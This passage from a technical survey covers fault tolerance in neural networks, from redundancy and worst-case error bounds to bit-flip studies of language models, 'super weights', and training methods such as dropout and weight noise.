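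Seeds somewhat larger than the minimum gave the best partial tolerance. They did better than copies of the smallest possible network and better than a full-sized network with modified training and no copies. Past a certain seed size, tolerance usually got worse again. Larger seeds leave room for fewer copies within the same total size, so a designer has to balance the quality of each group against the number of groups. Complete tolerance still requires at least three groups where a connection is essential.

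### Copying only the critical parts

Since most single faults do little harm, one option is to duplicate only the parts whose failure matters most. Mehrotra and colleagues suggested using sensitivity tests to find critical units and connections, or simply duplicating connections with large weights, especially near the output. They also noted that the system remains exposed to faults in the parts that were not duplicated.

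*ESupNNet* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in stored network parameters, notes that triple modular redundancy (TMR) in theory gives full fault tolerance but adds more than twice the original resources. It also describes a selective alternative, in which the designer runs a fault-injection campaign to identify the critical layers, protects those layers with full or approximate TMR, and runs a second campaign to check the result. The first campaign has to be statistically accurate, because any critical layer it misses will be left unprotected.

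Some methods protect smaller parts of the network. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) describes a tool by Bertoa and colleagues that finds a network's most sensitive channels and triples only their computations, while keeping accuracy at a level the user chooses. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) uses an explanation method to identify critical weights, then stores three copies of each. If a bit flip changes one copy from 0101 to 1101, the other two still hold 0101, and the voter restores that value.

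Voting among stored copies of a weight corrects a fault before the network uses the wrong value, so it doesn't matter how much the fault changed the weight. But this protects only the storage, and three correct copies won't help if the circuit that multiplies the weight by its input is broken. The vote has to come after the part that may fail, and anything after the vote needs some other protection.

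### When copies fail together

All these schemes rely on the faults leaving enough copies intact. Lyons and Vanderkulk explicitly assume in their formula that the three modules fail independently. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2016), in *When Neurons Fail*, also assume independent failures when they derive limits on how many neurons a network can lose without harming its result or needing to relearn. Phatak and Koren's guarantee covers one fault at a time, so it is useful only if two faults are unlikely to occur together.

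Even a small departure from independence can remove much of the benefit of redundancy. If three modules each fail with probability 0.01, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.0003. If a tenth of each module's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables all three together, such as a power fault, each module is as reliable as before, but the chance that at least two fail rises to about 0.0012, roughly four times as high. Adding more copies would reduce the risk from separate faults, but the shared cause would still disable the system with probability 0.001.

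Copies of hidden units on one chip may share a power supply, a memory or an arithmetic circuit. In May and Hammerstrom's wafer design, groups of units ran on one physical processor. If all the copies of a unit ran on the same processor, a single fault there could disable them all. Identical copies can also fail together without any damage if they receive the same misleading input.

Aircraft designers try to prevent redundant copies from failing for the same reason by making them different as well as separate. The Boeing 777's "triple-triple" architecture, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* describes, uses redundant power supplies and communication paths, and its computing channels use different microprocessors and compilers. This makes a flaw in one type of processor less likely to affect every channel. Running three copies of one trained network on three different processors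 would give the same protection against processor faults, but the copies would still have the same trained weights.

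## How one damaged weight reaches the output

Copying a network and voting on the outputs limits the harm when one copy goes wrong. How much redundancy a designer needs depends on how errors spread inside a single copy. A wrong number usually has to pass through several layers before it can change the answer, and the error can shrink or grow on the way.

### From one unit to the next layer

Suppose that a unit's output is wrong by an amount e. Each unit in the next layer multiplies that output by a weight w, so its sum shifts by w × e. If its correct sum is s and its activation function is f, Piuri's equations give

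change in output = f(s + we) − f(s)

Piuri used the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, in every layer but the last. His version levels off near −1 for very negative sums and near 1 for very positive ones. A unit whose sum lies in one of these flat regions is saturated, and a moderate shift in the sum hardly changes its output.

For example, suppose that a unit sticks at 0 when it should output 1, and that the weight to the next unit is 2. The next unit's sum then falls by 2. If the sum should have been 1, the output falls from 0.46 to −0.46. If it should have been 6, the output falls only from 0.995 to 0.964, because the unit is saturated. A large enough weight can still cause a large error in a saturated unit. If the weight were 8, the same fault would lower the sum from 6 to −2 and the output from 0.995 to −0.76.

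For small errors, a neuron's output changes by roughly w × e times the slope of its activation function at s. Each later layer multiplies the changes it receives by its own weights and adds them up. An error can therefore grow or shrink on its way to the output, and steeper slopes and larger weights make it larger. Errors that arrive by different routes may cancel. Piuri warned that this approximation often fails for digital hardware, where a single fault can cause a large error.

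A designer could train a network so that most of its units work deep in the flat regions. According to Piuri, this takes longer training and more precise weights, and slows the network down in use. Even then, masking is likely but not guaranteed, because some errors will be large enough to push a unit out of saturation.

The rectified linear unit, which the pump network uses, is flat only for negative sums. For the readings (2, 0), the second hidden unit's sum is −1.5 and its output is 0. An error that raises the sum by 1 leaves the output at 0, but one that raises it by 2 changes the output to 0.5. Once the sum is positive, the unit passes on every further increase in full, and its output has no upper limit.

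### Faulty weights and faulty units

Piuri tested these ideas on simulated networks that sorted patterns into six classes. He varied the number of units from the minimum the task required to about twice as many, then injected faults. Wrong weights had very little effect, even when he injected several at once. A single unit with a wrong output often caused many classification errors, including in networks with spare units.

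The equations suggest why a faulty weight did less harm than a faulty unit. A wrong weight disturbs the sum of only one unit, which may mask the error if it is saturated. When a unit's output is wrong, the sums of all the units in the next layer are disturbed, and every one of them would have to mask the error. Faults in the output layer did the most harm because no later layer could mask them. Piuri's summary that "even single errors affect the computation in a relevant way" is therefore true of faulty units in his experiments, but hardly of faulty weights.

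He also worked out when retraining can remove an error completely. Suppose one unit in a layer of ten fails and the designer disconnects it. Each unit in the next layer still has nine incoming weights to adjust. For that unit to behave exactly as before, its new weights must reproduce its old sum for every training pattern. With 50 patterns, the weights must satisfy 50 equations with nine unknowns, which is usually impossible unless many of the equations are redundant.

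Later layers might correct the remaining error, and a classifier can give the right answer even if its internal sums are slightly off. So retraining may work even when there is no exact solution. In the simulations, retraining removed nearly all the effect of faulty weights. It reduced the effect of faulty units, but left an error that Piuri considered too large to ignore in general.

### Faults in the worst places

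In the CMAC networks that Carter and colleagues tested, each input selects a fixed number of adjustable weights, and the output is their sum, with no activation function. If one of those weights changes by 0.3, so does the output. Neighbouring inputs share many of their weights, so what the network learns about one input carries over to others nearby. Using more weights per input widens this generalization.

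Carter and colleagues trained networks to reproduce simple curves, including one cycle of a sine wave, and then damaged some of the weights. They chose the weights whose failure would change the output most, starting with the largest for lost weights and the smallest for saturated weights. This made the test harsher than random damage, but it was not the worst case because they never placed two faults among the weights that a single input used.

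A simplified example shows why wider generalization reduced the harm from lost weights but increased the harm from saturated ones. Suppose the correct output is 1, each weight contributes an equal share of it, and a saturated weight rises to 1.

| | 4 weights per input | 16 weights per input |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value of each weight | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Output error if one weight is lost | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
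| Output error if one weight saturates | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Neighbouring inputs affected | 4 | 16 |

Spreading the output over more weights reduces each weight's contribution, so losing one causes a smaller error. But a saturated weight adds an error of nearly the same size whatever its normal value, and with wider generalization more inputs use that weight. Distributed representation therefore helped against lost weights but not against saturated ones.

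A single fault could raise the average error (the root mean square over all inputs) as much as tenfold. Because that average had typically been only about 0.001, it could stay small even though almost all the added error fell on a small group of neighbouring inputs. Carter and colleagues warned that such an error could be devastating in real-time control, where a robot arm might follow its path correctly except at one point.

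The harm also depended on the curve the network had learned. If the curve was a step, losing one large weight could move the step or split it in two. In a classifier, this would shift the boundary between two classes. One successful test on a smooth curve is therefore weak evidence of how the same kind of network will behave on another task.

### A worst-case limit

Both sets of experiments could cover only some networks, inputs and faults. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui instead calculated the largest error that a given number of failed units could cause for any input. For a network with L hidden layers, their limit is

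largest error = C × Σₗ [ fₗ × K^(L−l) × w_out × ∏ₘ (Nₘ − fₘ) × wₘ ]

The sum covers every hidden layer l, and the product covers the hidden layers m that come after it. The symbols have the following meanings:

- fₗ is the number of failed units in layer l, and Nₘ − fₘ is the number still working in layer m.
- wₘ is the size of the largest weight entering layer m, and w_out is the size of the largest weight to the output.
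- K is the steepest slope of the activation function. For the standard sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, K is 1/4.
- C is the largest value a failed unit can send. If units merely stop and output 0, C can be 1 for the standard sigmoid, since no unit had more than 1 to lose.

Each layer that an error crosses multiplies it by at most the product of the largest weight, the number of working units and K. If this product is greater than 1, a fault near the input can do more harm than one near the output. If it is less than 1, the error shrinks at each layer.

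Consider a network with two hidden layers of 20 standard sigmoid units each. The largest weight between the hidden layers is 0.1, and the largest weight to the output is 0.05. One failed unit in the second layer can change the output by at most 0.05. One failed unit in the first layer can change it by at most 0.25 × 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025.

Suppose the undamaged network is always within 0.02 of the correct value and the application allows an error of 0.10. The network then has 0.08 to spare.

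| Failed units, first layer | Failed units, second layer | Largest possible added error | Guaranteed to stay within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.075 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.050 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.074 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 0.100 | no |

If the largest weight between the hidden layers were 1 instead of 0.1, a single failure in the first layer could add an error of 0.25, and the guarantee would no longer hold. One unusually large weight could cause this, because the formula treats every connection in a layer as if it were as strong as the strongest. It also assumes that the slopes are as steep as possible and that no errors cancel. A network can therefore tolerate far more damage than the formula guarantees. The limit is useful because engineers can calculate it from the network's structure without testing every input and every combination of faults.

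El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also considered units that send arbitrary wrong values instead of stopping. Without a limit on those values, no neural network can tolerate even one such unit, because it can always send a number large enough to overwhelm the rest. They assumed a limit, partly because biological connections can carry only a limited signal. In a computer, the number format sets the limit, which is very large in the formats that many language models use.

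### Flipped bits in modern networks

A modern network usually runs on general-purpose chips, with its weights stored in memory as bits. A soft error is a fault that changes some of these bits without permanently damaging the chip. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, voltage noise and ageing components among the causes. It lists incoherent text and abrupt breakdowns among the possible effects on a language model.

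Designers sometimes accept more errors to save energy. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites a measurement in which lowering a memory chip's voltage cut the energy per access by 56%, but the bit error rate (the share of wrong bits) could exceed 10%.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) analysed bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. One bit stores the sign, eight store an exponent (a power of two), and seven store the remaining digits. Flipping one of those seven bits changes the number by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. But flipping the highest exponent bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

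Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate values of three networks, running 100 trials at each error rate. ResNet-50, an image classifier, kept its accuracy at error rates up to one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Its accuracy collapsed in some trials at 10⁻⁸ and was near zero in most trials at 10⁻⁷. The language model Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy at 10⁻¹⁰, and at 10⁻⁹ it did no better than guessing in any trial. At 10⁻⁹, the accuracy of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B had also collapsed in most trials.

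Ko and colleagues think the language models were more fragile partly because they are transformers. A transformer layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so an error can travel along this "skip connection" to later layers without passing through an activation function that might mask it. The attention mechanism, which combines information from different words, can also spread the error from one word to others. Size may also explain part of the difference, because at the same error rate, more flips occur in a network that stores more numbers.

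The position of the flipped bits mattered even more than the type of network. In Llama-3.2-1B, flips in the sign bit or mantissa did not noticeably reduce accuracy until the rate reached 10⁻⁵, while flips in the exponent could be catastrophic at 10⁻¹². When Ko and colleagues flipped only the highest exponent bit, at a rate that gave about 1.5 flips per trial, 10 of 100 trials fell to near chance. At a tenth of that rate, one trial did. Both results amount to roughly one collapse for every 15 flips, so flipping even the most dangerous bit was usually harmless, though a single flip could be enough to ruin the model.

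Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits how much a flipped bit can change them. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials of an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model, at an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. That error rate is over a hundred thousand times the rate at which all trials of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, though the models and tests differ.

The study measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. The study also identified single flips that could cause a collapse. A smaller range of numbers therefore made catastrophic faults rarer but did not eliminate them.

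These results describe memory without error correction. Ko and colleagues explain that current graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, store two bytes of check data for every 32-byte block, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit in the block. Some faults flip more than one. Meta reported that a 54-day training run of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs was interrupted 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average, by memory errors that the hardware detected but could not correct.

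Faults also occur outside memory. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) points out that most studies alter weights or intermediate values directly. Researchers can instead inject faults into the instructions a GPU carries out, or into its registers and other components. This is closer to how hardware fails but slower to simulate. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) adds that the effect of a fault in a language model is hard to predict because of the number of possible fault locations and the way errors pass between the stages of text generation. The bit error rate a network tolerates in its stored weights therefore can't be used directly as a tolerable failure rate for the chip.

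### Wrong calculations during training

Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware produces wrong results without warning. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause in large training runs is a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long use. Such a fault tests what Carter and colleagues called learning fault tolerance, because the network is still adjusting its weights when the fault occurs.

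Training does not necessarily correct these errors, even though each step adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, which measures the mismatch with the correct answers. In the 2025 study, the loss stayed similar to that of an undamaged run, but the weights drifted away from the values they would otherwise have had. This drift isn't necessarily harmful, since different sets of weights can perform equally well. However, a normal-looking loss is poor evidence that the hardware is sound.

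Other faults have more visible effects. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss. Others permanently changed the course of training or produced "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation, which spread through later calculations. Repeating the latest training step when a detector flagged a suspicious update limited the damage, but this protection came from the detector and the repeated step rather than from the network itself.

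The location of a fault also affects whether training recovers. In experiments on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found lasting deviations after faults in the calculations that determine how strongly each word draws on the others. For faults in the gradients, the values used to update each weight, the harm depended mostly on the size of the exponents and much less on the location.

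### Single weights that a model cannot lose

The bit-flip experiments don't show whether models fail only because a corrupted number becomes huge. Setting a weight to zero rules out that cause, since the weight then contributes nothing. If a language model spreads its knowledge evenly over billions of weights, losing one should make no visible difference.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered average accuracy only to 69.2%.

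The critical weight lies near the start of the network, in the second of the two weight layers that process each word separately. It multiplies a large value and produces an extremely large one, which skip connections then carry unchanged through the rest of the model, whatever the input text. Yu and colleagues call the weight a super weight and the extremely large value a super activation. Without the super weight, the model assigns too much probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", for example, the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model gave the highest probability, 9%, to "the".

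To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the large value where it first appears. Average accuracy recovered only to about 50%. The missing value therefore explains a good part of the damage, but the weight must also have other effects.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal in other models, using the locations that Yu's team had published for five of them. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. It also includes the Llama-7B result from Yu's team.

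| Model | Weights removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 75.3% | 39.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |

OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, although its multiple-choice accuracy seems to have held up fairly well. A model that can barely predict text may still rank the right answer above three fixed alternatives, so multiple-choice accuracy alone can make a badly damaged model look usable.

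In five other models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights they had identified and found no measurable effect. They concluded that the collapse is not universal. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for unusually large values during a calculation. The five unaffected models could still have critical weights that nobody removed.

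A small informal experiment suggests that training can repair much of the damage. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes removing a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance, an incomplete repair like those in Piuri's experiments. Training produced a different, more distributed solution instead of restoring the original weight.

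Attackers may also flip bits on purpose. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one chosen flip made Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models score below chance on two standard tests, with both 16-bit and 8-bit weights. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a simple check for extreme values would not have caught it. Subramanian and colleagues found that removing large weights had no effect in two of these model families, but changing a weight is a different fault from removing it.

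Such damage can affect more than one product, because developers often build new systems from the same published language model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that bit flips selected for language models also cut accuracy by at least half in the tested systems that combined those models with image processing.

### How tolerant modern networks are

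Modern networks tolerate some kinds of internal damage well. Subramanian and colleagues cite work showing that engineers can remove 30% to 50% of the weights from some pretrained transformers without retraining, provided they remove the smallest ones. Storing weights with fewer digits introduces a small error into nearly every weight, yet well-designed 8-bit versions of many models work almost as well as the originals. This tolerance can fairly be called inherent because it does not depend on added spare units or a voter.

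Llama-7B can tolerate the loss of almost any single weight, but not the super weight. If one randomly chosen weight dropped to zero, the chance of hitting the super weight would be about one in seven billion. The model therefore has almost perfect partial fault tolerance against single lost weights, but not complete fault tolerance. The partial score is the more useful figure for accidental losses, but high partial tolerance does not protect the model against someone who can choose the fault.

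Random bit flips are a more practical concern because they can make an unimportant weight enormous, and therefore dangerous. Ko and colleagues' protection scheme provides good evidence that size is the main problem. When the scheme detects a number in the wrong range, it substitutes a typical value from the correct range, without recovering the exact one. With this crude correction, Llama-3.2-1B kept working up to an error rate of 10⁻⁶ and lost only a little accuracy at 10⁻⁵, whereas the unprotected model had mostly collapsed at 10⁻⁹.

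The early claim that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant therefore holds for small errors spread over many weights and for the loss of most individual weights. It fails for very large errors and for the few weights that some models depend on. Larger networks still have these weaknesses, and a safe design needs error correction, limits on extreme values or training that prepares the network for damage.

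## Training a network to withstand damage

Ordinary training measures only the mistakes of an intact network. Suppose two hidden units contribute to an output that should be 1. The contributions could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. All three pairs add up to 1, so training does not favor any of them, but the output can change by very different amounts when a unit fails.

| Contributions | Squared error, intact | Average squared error after losing one unit |
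|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and −2 | 0 | 6.5 |

If the network also suffers faults during training, the last column becomes part of the error that training reduces, and the even split wins.

### Disabling units at random

Séquin and Clay proposed the simplest version of this idea in 1990. As Jim, Horne and Giles describe it, they disabled random hidden units during training. The procedure is a small change to backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight affects the error:

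1. Choose one or more hidden units at random and hold their outputs at a fixed value, such as zero.
2. Run a training example through the damaged network and compare the output with the correct answer.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error.
4. Restore the units and repeat with a new random choice.

This lowers the average error over the faults that occur in training. It does not guarantee that the network will survive any particular fault, and it can make the intact network slightly worse. In the two-unit example, if half of the training steps use the intact network and half remove one unit, the average error is lowest when each unit contributes 0.6, so the intact network outputs 1.2 instead of 1. That error would probably be acceptable in a classifier but might not be in an aircraft controller.

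In *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, Segee and Carter (1994) trained two types of network with intermittent faults. The training "dramatically" improved Gaussian radial basis function networks, in which each hidden unit has a centre and responds most strongly to inputs near it. But it brought "only marginal improvement" to multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary layered networks of weighted sums. Phatak and Koren's later summary of this contrast is therefore accurate.

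Segee's dissertation describes experiments in which networks learned to reproduce a sine wave while 1, 5, 10 or 20 units failed intermittently. After this training, losing any single weight from the radial basis network either made no difference or made the output more accurate.

An improvement after damage is to be expected if some units are always missing during training. Suppose 100 units contribute equally to an output that should be 1, and 20 of them are off at every training step. The best contribution for each unit is then 1/80, or 0.0125, so the output is 1.25 when all 100 units work. Losing one lowers it to 1.2375, which is closer to the right answer. If something similar happened in Segee's network, part of its apparent tolerance came from the intact network being less accurate.

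Segee explained the difference between the two types of network by comparing the frequencies in the activation function with those in the curve to be learned. When they don't match, learning is difficult and the trained network is sensitive to lost weights. A sigmoid unit rises once and then stays level, so a perceptron has to build a wave out of parts that largely cancel, like the 3 and −2 above. If this explanation is right, the poor result for perceptrons may depend on the task as much as on the network. Other researchers saw clearer gains when they trained perceptrons to classify, where a small output error often leaves the answer unchanged.

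### Dropout

Dropout, which became a standard technique in the 2010s, uses almost the same operation for a different purpose. It switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability at each training step to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

After training, all the units work again, and the designer scales down their outgoing weights to correct for the overshoot. If 80% of the units were active in training, the designer multiplies the weights by 0.8, which brings the output of 1.25 in the example above back to 1. A network that develops faults during use needs a different compromise, because it has to work both with and without the missing units.

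The 2014 journal article that presented dropout in full is partly motivated by a theory of sexual reproduction, and does not appear to cite Séquin and Clay or other work on fault tolerance. But dropout improves generalization, meaning performance on new examples, and the earlier researchers had noticed the same benefit from training with faults. Judd and Munro, in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, cite a 1992 paper in which Clay and Séquin reported it.

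### Hidden units as an error-correcting code

Judd and Munro trained networks with a harsher fault than a silent unit. Their hidden units gave outputs between −1 and 1, and a "misfire" multiplied a unit's correct output by −1.

Judd and Munro used an encoder task, in which one of eight inputs is active and the network has to activate the matching output. They trained four networks with 30 hidden units each (8-30-8), using a different misfire probability for the hidden units in each network: 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested the networks at probabilities from 0.05 to 1, averaging each test point over 1,000 random inputs with random faults. An answer counted as correct if the most active output was the right one.

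Networks trained with more misfires coped better with misfires in the tests. Only one network was trained at each misfire probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the benefit usually is. Networks also converged reliably faster at misfire probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.15 than with no misfires.

Coding theory offers an explanation. An error-correcting code represents each message as a string of bits, called a codeword. The distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, and the code keeps this distance large. If every pair differs in at least five positions, a receiver can correct any two flipped bits, because the damaged string is still closest to the original codeword. In an encoder network, the pattern across the hidden units acts as the codeword, and a misfire flips a bit.

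Judd and Munro trained 100 networks of size 16-30-16 at each misfire probability and measured the distances between codewords to see whether training had moved them apart. Both the average and the minimum distance grew with the misfire probability until it approached 0.5. At 0.5, a unit is as likely to be wrong as right, so its output carries no information. At misfire probabilities above 0.25, the minimum distances lay between two limits from coding theory, a lower one that some code is certain to reach and an upper one that no code can exceed. Ordinary backpropagation did not spread the codewords as widely.

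Training also concentrated protection where faults occurred. Judd and Munro trained 4-10-4 networks in which units misfired only when one particular input was active. The codeword for that input moved further from the other codewords than those were from one another.

### The three-fold repetition code

In the experiments so far, each hidden unit misfired independently. Judd and Munro also tried a correlated pattern on a task with four inputs and six hidden units. They split the hidden units into two groups of three and allowed at most one misfire in each group.

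If two misfires could occur anywhere among the six units, a code that always corrected them could have only two messages. The restriction allows four. With 0 and 1 standing for the two states of a hidden unit, the codewords are 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. Each half repeats one bit three times, so a majority vote within the half recovers it. Suppose the network sends 000111 and the second and fifth units misfire, giving 010101. The left half has two 0s and the right half has two 1s, so the votes give 0 and 1, the original message.

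An output unit that switches on when a weighted sum passes a threshold cannot decode this code directly from the six hidden units. The output unit for 000000, for example, has to stay on for the nine patterns with a single 1 in each half, such as 100100, but off for the six patterns with two 1s in one half and none in the other, because a pattern like 110000 is 111000 with one misfire. Each hidden unit is at 1 in a third of the patterns in each group (three of the nine and two of the six), so the average weighted sum is the same for both groups, whatever the weights. If all nine sums pass the threshold, at least one of the six must pass it too.

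Judd and Munro concluded that a 4-6-4 network would not decode the code accurately even if training found it. They added a layer of two units that never misfired, making a 4-6-2-4 network, and training then found the repetition code. Each added unit can take the majority of one half of the six hidden units, so the output units only have to combine two clean signals.

The extra layer is necessary only if each output has to make its own yes-or-no decision. Judd and Munro scored the 8-30-8 networks by taking the most active output as the answer, and under that rule four outputs can decode the message directly. If each 0 counts as −1 and each 1 as +1, and L and R are the sums over the left and right halves, the four outputs compute −L − R, −L + R, L − R and L + R. For 110000, L is 1 and R is −3, so the largest output is L − R = 4, which correctly stands for 111000.

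In effect, the 4-6-2-4 network learned triple modular redundancy, which depends on a reliable voter. The protection also holds only for the faults used in training. If two units in the same half misfire, 000000 becomes 110000, and the vote returns the wrong message.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards disturbed every weight a little instead of removing or reversing whole units. At each step, a weight w becomes w(1 + d), where d is a small random number that averages zero. Each weight gets its own d, whereas noise on an input disturbs the signals through all the weights leaving that input together.

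The effect on training follows from a second-order expansion, which approximates a small change in the output by its slope and curvature with respect to each weight. Let e be the output minus its target, so that the error without noise is ½e². The noise changes the output by roughly

Σᵢ dᵢwᵢ × slopeᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢdⱼwᵢwⱼ × curvatureᵢⱼ

Adding this change to e, squaring the total and averaging over the noise removes most of the terms. Those with a single d average to zero, and so do products of two different weights' d, because they are independent. Only the squares remain. If v is the average of d², then

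average error ≈ ½e² + ½v Σᵢ wᵢ² × [slopeᵢ² + e × curvatureᵢᵢ]

The squared-slope term is never negative. It grows when the output depends heavily on particular weights, so training with noise favours solutions that spread the dependence evenly. If the output is a plain sum, w × slope is a weight's contribution, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared contributions. For the three pairs at the start, the sums are 0.5, 1 and 13, so the pairs rank in the same order under weight noise as under lost units.

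The curvature term can be positive or negative, and it shrinks as e approaches zero. Murray and Edwards thought it could help early in training by steering the weights toward promising regions, even where the current error was higher.

This calculation is reliable only for small disturbances, and losing a weight is a large one (d = −1). Murray and Edwards therefore tested the effect by simulation. One network had to tell eyes from other parts of a face in 16 × 16 pixel images, and another had to recognise the 26 letters from 5 × 5 pixel patterns. They trained 35 versions of each network at noise levels of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the weight's size, reducing the noise to 1% near the end of training. They also kept the networks small to limit their natural redundancy.

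When Murray and Edwards then removed up to a quarter of the weights at random, the networks trained with noise kept more of their accuracy. Undamaged networks also classified new faces more accurately, with accuracy rising from 67.9% when trained without noise to 75.4% when trained with 40% noise. This is good evidence that noise helped in these two tasks, but not that it always does. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that adding a little noise to the weights and thresholds was effective only "under certain circumstance".

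A related approach, a form of regularization, adds a penalty for large weights directly to the training error. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* states that training with noise or faults is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes squared weights. The paper compares two networks of the same design, one trained with regularization and one without. With 60% of their units stuck at zero, the regularized network was 93.5% accurate and the other 69.1%. With half of their convolutional filters (groups of weights that detect local features in an image) stuck at zero, the accuracies were 79.9% and 51.4%.

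### Setting a limit on the damage

Noise, random faults and regularization all leave open how bad the worst fault can be. Neti, Schneider and Young (1992), in *Maximally fault tolerant neural networks*, sought a guaranteed level of tolerance by making it a condition of the solution. For the loss of any one hidden unit, a simple version of such a problem is

minimise E₀(w), subject to Eⱼ(w) ≤ E₀(w) + c for every hidden unit j

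Here w stands for all the weights, E₀ is the error of the intact network, Eⱼ is its error after unit j fails, and c is the extra error the designer will accept.

Some limits are impossible to meet with too few units. If the units' contributions must add up to exactly 1 and losing any one unit may change the total by at most 0.3, three units are too few, because at least one must contribute a third or more. Four units contributing 0.25 each are enough. The method can therefore show a designer that the network is too small.

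Neti and colleagues applied their method to a model of how the auditory system locates a sound from the way the outer ear filters it. Their numerical experiments indicated that this problem had solutions with "uniform fault tolerance". These solutions generalized better than those from ordinary backpropagation.

A guarantee of this type covers only the listed faults, on the examples used to calculate the errors. A limit for single lost units would not cover two simultaneous losses or a unit stuck at a high value. Checking the limits also takes a lot of computation, since a network with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 versions with one unit lost. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* adds that ordinary gradient descent cannot handle a limit on the worst case directly, and that approximating the limit yields only partial fault tolerance.

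Nait-Charif and Ito, in *A learning algorithm for fault tolerant feedforward neural networks*, used a method that needs less computation. In each training cycle, their algorithm estimates how much losing each weight would affect the output, then shrinks the weight with the largest estimate. This targets the worst fault instead of the average one, but the estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, the same kind of approximation that Murray and Edwards used. The approximation may be poor for a fault as large as losing a weight.

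### Training with random bit errors

Modern versions of fault training often imitate faults in digital memory. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) wanted networks that could withstand the bit flips in low-voltage memory. Standard error correction would not be enough, because at a bit error rate of 1%, about 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors, and the usual codes can correct only one.

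Each step of their training method works as follows:

1. Cut any weight outside a chosen range back to the nearest limit, and convert the weights to short integers.
2. Run a batch of examples through the network and calculate how each weight should change.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p, run the same batch again and calculate the changes for the damaged network.
4. Combine the two sets of changes and apply them to the undamaged, full-precision weights.

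Running both versions protects the accuracy of the intact network. Stutz and colleagues also waited until the network had learned something before flipping any bits, because errors from the start could prevent it from learning at all.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with 5.5 million weights. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers with 8-bit weights, averaged over 50 random patterns of bit flips. Each row adds one measure to those used in the row above.

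| Measure | No bit errors | 0.5% of bits | 1% of bits | 1.5% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More robust integer format | 4.3 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
| Weights limited to ±0.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Random bit errors in training (p = 1%) | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

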